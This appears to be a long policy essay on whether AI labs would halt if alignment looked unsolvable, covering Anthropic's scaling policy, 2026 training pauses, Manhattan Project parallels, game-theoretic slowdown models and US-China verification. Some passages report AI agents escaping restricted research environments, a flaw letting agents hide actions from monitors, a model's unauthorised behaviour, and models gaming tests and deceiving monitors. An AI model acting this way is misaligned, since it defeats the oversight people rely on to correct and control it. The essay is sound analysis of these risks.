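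Promising to stop is also easy if you are sure you will never have to. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "we have to shut the labs down" if AI models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. He also called the fears a distraction.

Most of the people judging the evidence at Anthropic would be people who had decided to build. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Amodei, as chief executive, and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough, so Amodei would be helping to judge whether he had been wrong. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends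 heavily on competitors' systems being dangerous anyway. Since April the trust has also been able to ask for outside reviews.

Their judgement will be harder to check as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

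### When Anthropic's own policy requires a delay

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. Version 3.0 has three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

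| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
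| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The policy doesn't define how many months make a lead "significant".

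Suppose Anthropic decided that nobody could align a highly capable model, and OpenAI was three months from building one. The commitment to delay while in the lead wouldn't apply, because a competitor would soon catch up. The commitment to match competitors' safety wouldn't apply either, because OpenAI couldn't make a strong argument that it had contained a risk nobody could contain. The policy would therefore leave Anthropic free to carry on in the case that Amodei's promise is about. Anthropic would also be free to stop, since it clarified in April that it can pause development whenever it thinks fit.

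In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old rule was less binding than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to notice danger, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, disliked the change at first but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow in practice.

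They still see a loss, because breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas admitting in a report that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifying going ahead probably won't draw either.

### Would it matter if one company stopped?

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a form of the build-first argument, so it fails if nobody can align advanced AI.

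Amodei's promise and the company's policy could conflict if Anthropic were safer than its competitors but still not safe. Suppose Anthropic put its own chance of losing control at 40 per cent and its closest competitor's at 60 per cent. Building AI with a 40 per cent risk of losing control would not be building it safely, so by Amodei's promise the company should stop. But under the policy it could argue that the alternative was worse and continue with the approval of its board and the trust.

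Stopping might help even if competitors didn't immediately follow. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. A company that gives up billions of dollars because it thinks the problem is hopeless is more convincing than one that publishes a warning. But a competitor could decide that Anthropic had lacked the skill to solve the problem.

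In June, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is a good reason for one company not to decide the pace for everybody, but any company could still slow itself down.

### What stopped in 2026

Both companies did stop some of their work in the autumn:

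| What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending 1 October | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error |
| OpenAI's rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | The model's unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better alignment and protection of the model's weights |

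OpenAI treated its September escape as a fault it could repair. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then patched the flaws, cut off internet access, and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. These repairs made escape harder, but OpenAI could hardly have learned in 11 days how to train a model that wouldn't try to escape.

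Outsiders had not confirmed all of OpenAI's fixes either. In October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

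OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to a doubt about alignment, because the trouble was the model's own behaviour. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. But OpenAI gave up on one release without giving up on alignment, and it resumed training its frontier models three days after the announcement.

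Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its general abilities from data. Amodei explains that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

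That is how a company behaves if it thinks alignment needs more work rather than that it is impossible. The pause is also short. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company that lost six weeks would still make about 77 per cent more progress in a year than before. Anthropic will lose less than that, because its smaller-scale research is continuing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

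Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This gives researchers a little time to examine the model before it helps build its successor. Safety work is exempt, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, observes that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

The post's main complaint is that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, so they can't check that the pause happened. It accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company had disclosed the delay in its October prospectus for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. According to the post, Anthropic said in the prospectus that the delay was to protect the weights from theft. Alignment may therefore have mattered less to the original decision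 than the November essay suggests.

### Doubts inside the companies

Some employees have gone further than their employers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They were debating whether Anthropic and OpenAI should ever release their newest models, and whether to keep training new ones.

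Some of these sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training halted, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. One worry was that rewarding models for passing tests teaches them to game the tests. Another was that the most advanced internal models gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. A researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

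An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company may slow or hold back releases even when doing so is costly, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The second point is right, and it is a reason not to treat a cancelled release as a halt in development, since a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own research may be using it to build the next one.

People at both companies have serious doubts about whether alignment is solvable, but neither company has stopped anything because of them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and no longer understood how serious the risks were.

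### The physicists and the atmosphere

The builders of the atomic bomb faced a similar question in 1942. Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton later wrote that they agreed never to make the bomb without a firm and reliable conclusion that this couldn't happen.

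The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had said he would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations had come out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who did some of the earliest calculations, insisted that the reaction was impossible, so the figure may not have come from any real estimate. It is still a far stricter limit on acceptable risk than any AI company has offered. In the two-state model, a builder would stop at three in a million only if catastrophe were about 333,000 times as bad as success was good. Amodei has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. If Anthropic accounted for only a thousandth of that danger, its share would still be about 33 times Compton's limit.

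The physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945, after convincing themselves that the air would not burn. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, 13 months after the test. They compared the energy that fusion would release in heated air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Even so, they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made further work "highly desirable".

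The calculation favoured going ahead, so nobody had to keep the promise, and the case doesn't show whether responsible builders would stop if the danger were real. Compton's question was also much easier to answer than Amodei's, because physicists already understood the main processes well enough to put bounds on them. Nobody can yet do that for the behaviour of a superintelligence. Even good physicists make mistakes. In 1954 American bomb designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. If a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such a mistake, it can't establish that the risk is as low as three in a million.

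### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The bomb project also shows what can happen when the reason for racing disappears. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort, and he left. The project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The United States dropped the bomb on Japan in August.

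In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their predictions were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The war with Japan was a serious reason to stay, but many of them had started for a different reason.

Rotblat's case is only indirect evidence about AI, because he lost his belief that a rival was close behind, not his belief that people could control the result. It suggests that a large project can continue after the original reason for it is gone, because by then it has a staff, a budget and other uses. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was similar in that he acted on his conclusion and the company kept building.

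### Why the most optimistic developer goes ahead

People who want to build advanced AI also have a motive to believe that they can align it. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich has observed that when we want to believe something, we ask whether the evidence allows it, and when we don't, we ask whether the evidence forces us to. The evidence about alignment is mixed enough to allow optimism and doesn't force pessimism, so a developer can go on thinking the problem is solvable without ignoring any particular fact.

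The financial incentives not to stop are now very large. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and its prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors. If its leaders decided that nobody could build advanced AI safely, they would have to tell those investors that the company's main business had no future. This doesn't prove that they are wrong about alignment, and critics who have built their reputations on predicting disaster also have a motive to keep their views.

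Resignations can make a company's researchers more optimistic on average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of 100 researchers put the chance of losing control of AI at 10 per cent and the other half put it at 40, for an average of 25. If 20 of the more worried ones leave, the average falls to about 21 without any new evidence.

In the small model described earlier, the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk may build even when the average estimate is right, and this becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose again that the true risk is 30 per cent, that developers build if they estimate the risk at below 17 per cent, and that estimates typically err by 10 points either way. A single developer then has roughly a 10 per cent chance of building. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one builds is about 40 per cent.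 If wishful thinking also lowers every estimate by 5 points, that chance rises to about 70 per cent.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, whoever is most in favour decides, and that person is more likely than the others to have made an optimistic mistake. Real developers read the same research, so their errors overlap and the effect would be smaller than in the example. But persuading most developers that nobody can control AI would not be enough if one capable developer remained unconvinced.

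### What the pauses are worth

The companies' defenders can reply that optimism hasn't stopped the companies from responding to evidence. OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed a training run even though nothing had gone wrong. Tech Trenches also quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. These decisions were about particular models and didn't require anyone to believe that alignment was impossible. A company could in principle stop for years by deciding every few months that its next model still wasn't ready.

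These delays are good evidence against the view that racers never stop. They are weaker evidence that racers would stop for long, because none of them clearly made a company give up its place in the race. Anthropic's latest delay may have cost its shareholders nothing. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a stock index.

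Anthropic could face a harder test in January. If it finds its alignment work unfinished and extends the delay while OpenAI pulls ahead, that will be much better evidence that Amodei will keep his promise than the first six weeks were.

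## Whether rivals who think alignment solvable can still agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone gives its competitors an advantage, so most people who want a slowdown want everyone to slow down together. They can want this without thinking alignment is hopeless.

The model of two rival states gave each of them two options, building or holding back. In a joint slowdown both still build, but later and with more care. Suppose that slowing down halves the winner's risk of losing control and leaves each state equally likely to finish first. A state that secretly breaks the agreement is sure to finish first, but it runs the higher risk that comes with haste. If its rival finds out in time, both go back to racing. With the same payoffs as before, one state can expect:

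| Risk of losing control in a race | Both race | Both slow down | Cheats undetected | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.59 | −1.54 | +1.88 | 99% |
| 10% | −2.35 | −1.93 | +0.80 | 87% |
| 30% | −4.05 | −2.78 | −1.60 | 48% |
| 50% | −5.75 | −3.63 | −4.00 | None |

Slowing down together is better than racing in every row, so a state can want an agreement even if it thinks alignment will probably work out. But optimism makes the agreement much harder to keep. A state that thinks rushing carries a 50 per cent risk wouldn't cheat even if nobody could catch it, but one that puts the risk at 1 per cent gains almost nothing from the slowdown and much more from cheating.

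The table leaves out the harm that delay can cause. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. For the state in the top row, any harm from delay above about 0.04 would outweigh the benefit of slowing down.

### Needing more time than a race allows

Two developers who both expect to solve alignment eventually can agree to slow down if neither expects to solve it while racing. They don't have to agree on how long it will take. Amodei wants an extra year or two and Lifland wants many years, but both could sign a two-year slowdown and debate extending it later.

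To agree to slow down, rivals have to believe that both sides would use the extra time for alignment. The agreement fails if one side thinks the race already leaves enough time, perhaps because it expects AI systems to do the alignment work in months. That side would see the slowdown as a favour to its rival. Even two sides that start out equally worried could fall out during the slowdown if one decides that it has finished its alignment work.

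### Fearing the other side's mistakes

A state that trusts its own engineers and distrusts its rival's has a reason to race, but also a reason to want its rival to slow down. Suppose each state puts its own risk at 10 per cent and the other's at 50 per cent, and a joint slowdown halves both risks. Racing is then worth −3.35 to each state, and slowing down is worth −2.43. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the greater care each expects the other to take.

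Each side might accept limits on itself in order to get limits on the other, but each would much rather limit only its rival. A state that thinks it is already careful will regard inspectors in its own laboratories as a waste of time, and it may look for ways to slow its rival that don't require the rival's consent, such as export controls.

### Sharing safety methods and incident reports

Rivals can tell each other what went wrong and how they fixed it without either slowing down. This form of cooperation requires the least trust. In the model, the rival that comes second loses 5 if the winner keeps control and 10 if it doesn't, so even the loser is better off if the winner knows how to avoid an accident.

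That reasoning fails for anyone who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe. If Bessent literally means that there is no day after tomorrow if China wins, he has no reason to make a Chinese victory safer. Sharing can also speed up a race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly out of alignment research, and it helped turn language models into products people would pay for. Incident reports reveal what a developer's models can do and how it tests them. Anthropic didn't give Congressman Casar all the logs he asked for, even though he was asking on behalf of its own country.

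### The July letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow it down was a good response.

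Most of the signatories presumably think somebody can build advanced AI safely, since building it is their employers' business, though Hubinger's remarks about Anthropic having no plan show that working there doesn't prove someone believes this. The signatories also asked for the ability to slow down later if necessary, which optimists can easily support.

The Institute for Progress found reasonable evidence for the claim about automation and much less for the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic leaders have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, while METR, in a simple forecast, projected that it will do over 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. But as of August, Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent acceleration in what models can do.

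The institute therefore proposes conditional pacing. Experts would set thresholds in advance for which uses of AI in AI research are likely to be severely dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power into safety research, protective measures or useful products. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same agreement. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research expects the condition never to apply, so they expect to lose nothing by agreeing. The proposal is less attractive to someone who expects to automate research soon and safely, because they would cross the threshold and have to divert resources for what they see as no reason. Their support then depends on whether they helped choose the threshold and accept the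 analysis behind it.

### Amodei's three steps

The first step in Amodei's September plan is to let in embedded evaluators, which a company can do alone. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Like Hassett, Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. He considers this step the key to verifying any later promise about speed.

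Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

Amodei is cautious about the final step of his plan. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he briefly considers a global pause while governments reach an agreement, but calls such an agreement "unlikely". He also calls keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" a key part of pacing. By November, he was summarising the third step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

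The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed with the co-founder that "we need to pace the frontier", and said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, also supported him. Competitors with such different interests don't often agree so quickly, but their agreement doesn't commit any of them to a date for slowing down.

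Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share is dangerous and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. A limit that preserves the companies' current ranking benefits the leader. Amodei himself describes being able to slow down together without giving up commercial advantage as a benefit for companies.

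Trump rejected the idea with his remark about whoever wins AI. The newsletter writer Alberto says Altman suggested the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize instead. In China, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments were already talking about AI. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI, held alongside trade negotiations in September. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this first dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

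After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the subject. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term.

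On 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. In September, he had said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. He evidently sees no contradiction between trying to win and sharing safety practices.

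Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but achieved little. In its summary, China called for both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) calls that agreement "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

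Even that understanding is loose. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It also deals with a different problem, since a country can require human approval for every strike and still race to build superintelligence.

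By the start of December, the governments had agreed to share information but had reached no agreement on how fast to develop AI. The dialogue is still worth having because a working incident channel might stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

### Chinese companies without a treaty

Thorbecke is more encouraged by what Chinese companies have been doing. One analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of them. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside assessments of severe risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek has paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot AI reduced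 the hacking ability of its newest model, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful version closed.

Many Americans support premise 4 by claiming that Chinese developers don't care about safety, and these steps weaken that claim. They don't show that the companies are as careful as American ones, and publishing a report is easier than accepting a delay. But companies in different countries can copy one another's safety practices without a treaty, much as Amodei hopes companies will within the industry.

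Tang Jie of Z.AI, who has promised his employees two years of work toward AI that improves itself, now says such work will require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world". He is a clear example of someone who intends to build the technology, thinks people can manage it, and still wants an agreement.

### Would someone build it anyway?

The premise that someone will build advanced AI regardless is partly a guess about what rivals would do if nobody were monitoring them. Verification lets rivals observe some of what they would otherwise have to guess. It can give China or America time to respond if the other breaks an agreement, though it can't guarantee that either will comply.

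For an optimist, being watched matters more than watching its rival. A state that puts its risk at 10 per cent would rather build alone than go slowly, so learning that its rival has slowed down only makes cheating more tempting. It keeps to the agreement because it knows its rival would probably notice cheating and start racing again. Two optimists therefore need strong verification in both directions, while two pessimists could manage with much less.

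Katzke and Futerman think such verification is feasible. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and say those are the conditions under which countries have successfully verified past agreements. They also expect that only well-resourced states could afford one, so there would be few places to monitor.

I find the claim about separateness hard to reconcile with the AI industry of 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence sell chatbots and programming tools, and they can use the same chips to serve customers and to train a successor model. Satellites and electricity records can help to find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. The activity that worries Amodei most, AI doing AI research, consists largely of writing and running code, so an inspector would need close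 access to distinguish it from ordinary programming.

Close inspection creates a new danger, because an inspector who can see how a company trains its models can also learn how to copy them. METR's staff can work inside Anthropic because both sides expect them to keep its secrets. Neither government would give the other's inspectors that access. Engineers may be able to build devices that confirm what a chip is doing without revealing the details, but nobody has yet shown that such devices would work between hostile states.

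The Institute for Progress wants America to start developing verification technology now. It proposes a consortium of government and industry, test sites for the hardware, prize competitions, and one data centre in which outsiders could verify everything. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor foreign computing power without permission. The number of proposals suggests that much of the technology is still missing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say the purpose is to enable agreements between "mutually distrustful parties".

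Critics can also point to the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. The treaty had no inspections, so it is a poor test of what inspections can do. The West learned much of the truth from defectors, which suggests that an AI agreement should not only count chips but also protect employees who report violations.

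Each side also has to detect cheating early enough to respond, and the side that is behind has less time to do so. If China is seven months behind and cheats, it has to make up seven months of progress before it takes the lead, so America has some time to notice. If America cheats, China immediately falls further behind. The follower therefore needs faster and more reliable verification than the leader, and any measure that widens the gap increases that need.

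### Frightening China while restricting its chips

Noah Smith argues that people who worry about AI have to make China "properly scared". The model lends some support to this, because deterring a cheat takes an 87 per cent chance of detection when the risk is 10 per cent, but only a 48 per cent chance when the risk is 30 per cent.

Agreement is harder because the Americans who warn China about AI's dangers often also ask Washington to cut off China's chip supply. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, says Amodei agitates for an AI Cold War while denying it, and cites Amodei's description of his own position on China as "hawkish". A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain from an agreement that requires it to stay behind.

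That depends on how much the official fears losing control of AI. Suppose he gives China a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, and a joint slowdown would again halve the risk of losing control. If he puts that risk at 10 per cent, he should accept the slowdown only if China's chance of winning stays above about 25 per cent. If he puts it at 30 per cent, he should accept even if China's chance falls to about 12 per cent. A more fearful China would therefore agree to slow down under tighter chip controls, and a China with better access to chips would agree with less fear. Warning China about the risk while tightening controls is awkward, because the controls give Beijing a reason to disbelieve the warning.

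Amodei argues that America can't slow down without a lead, so export controls are what make an American slowdown possible. The Institute for Progress adds that a larger lead would give America more leverage in negotiations. But the controls give America leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. Otherwise they may slow China down, but they give China no reason to agree to anything.

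The autumn's diplomacy had the same problem. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip restrictions and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new curbs to test relations further. Talks on AI continued anyway, so the controls haven't made cooperation impossible, but so far neither side has had to give up anything to cooperate.

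Chinese evidence is likely to persuade Chinese officials more than American essays would. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory tested five leading open models and found that the basic ingredients for losing human control were already present and measurable. She also thinks the Communist Party's obsession with control gives it little reason to allow machines it can't control. Americans can change their minds too. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, bought an advertisement telling Trump to win "the AI War". In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

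### Building it together

Some people would end the race by combining the rival projects into one. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium and note that others have suggested a single international superintelligence project. With only one project, no country would lose a race to another, and the project's engineers could take as long as they needed.

In theory, a joint project should appeal strongly to optimists. If the partners share the benefits, success is worth 1 to each state instead of 2 to the winner, and neither suffers a defeat. With a 5 per cent risk of losing control, the joint project is then worth +0.45 to each state, compared with −1.93 for a slow race at the same risk. But the project is better than building nothing only if the risk is below about 9 per cent. At higher risks, states that trusted each other enough to share a superintelligence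 would do better to agree not to build one.

Countries have shared large scientific projects before. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has members that were once at war with each other. But nobody can use a particle accelerator to take over the world, so CERN's members never had to decide who could hold that kind of power.

The partners in an AI project would probably agree easily that nobody should switch the system on until it was safe, but they would find it much harder to agree on what to use it for. Medical research and clean energy might be uncontroversial, but stopping a dangerous project in a third country would mean spying on that country and perhaps coercing it. Giving every partner a veto might leave the system idle during an emergency, while under majority rule America and China would each worry about being outvoted.

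The states would also have to decide where to put a joint project. The host country's army could seize the building, and a partner that copied the weights could leave and continue alone. Even an honest partner's engineers would go home knowing how to build a superintelligence. The states could divide the keys needed to run the system so that none could run it without the others, but they would have to trust that the keys worked and that no copy existed.

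Solving alignment would make the dispute between rival states worse, because whoever controlled the project would have the power that each state was racing to keep from the other. If engineers can't align the system, it makes little difference who controls it.
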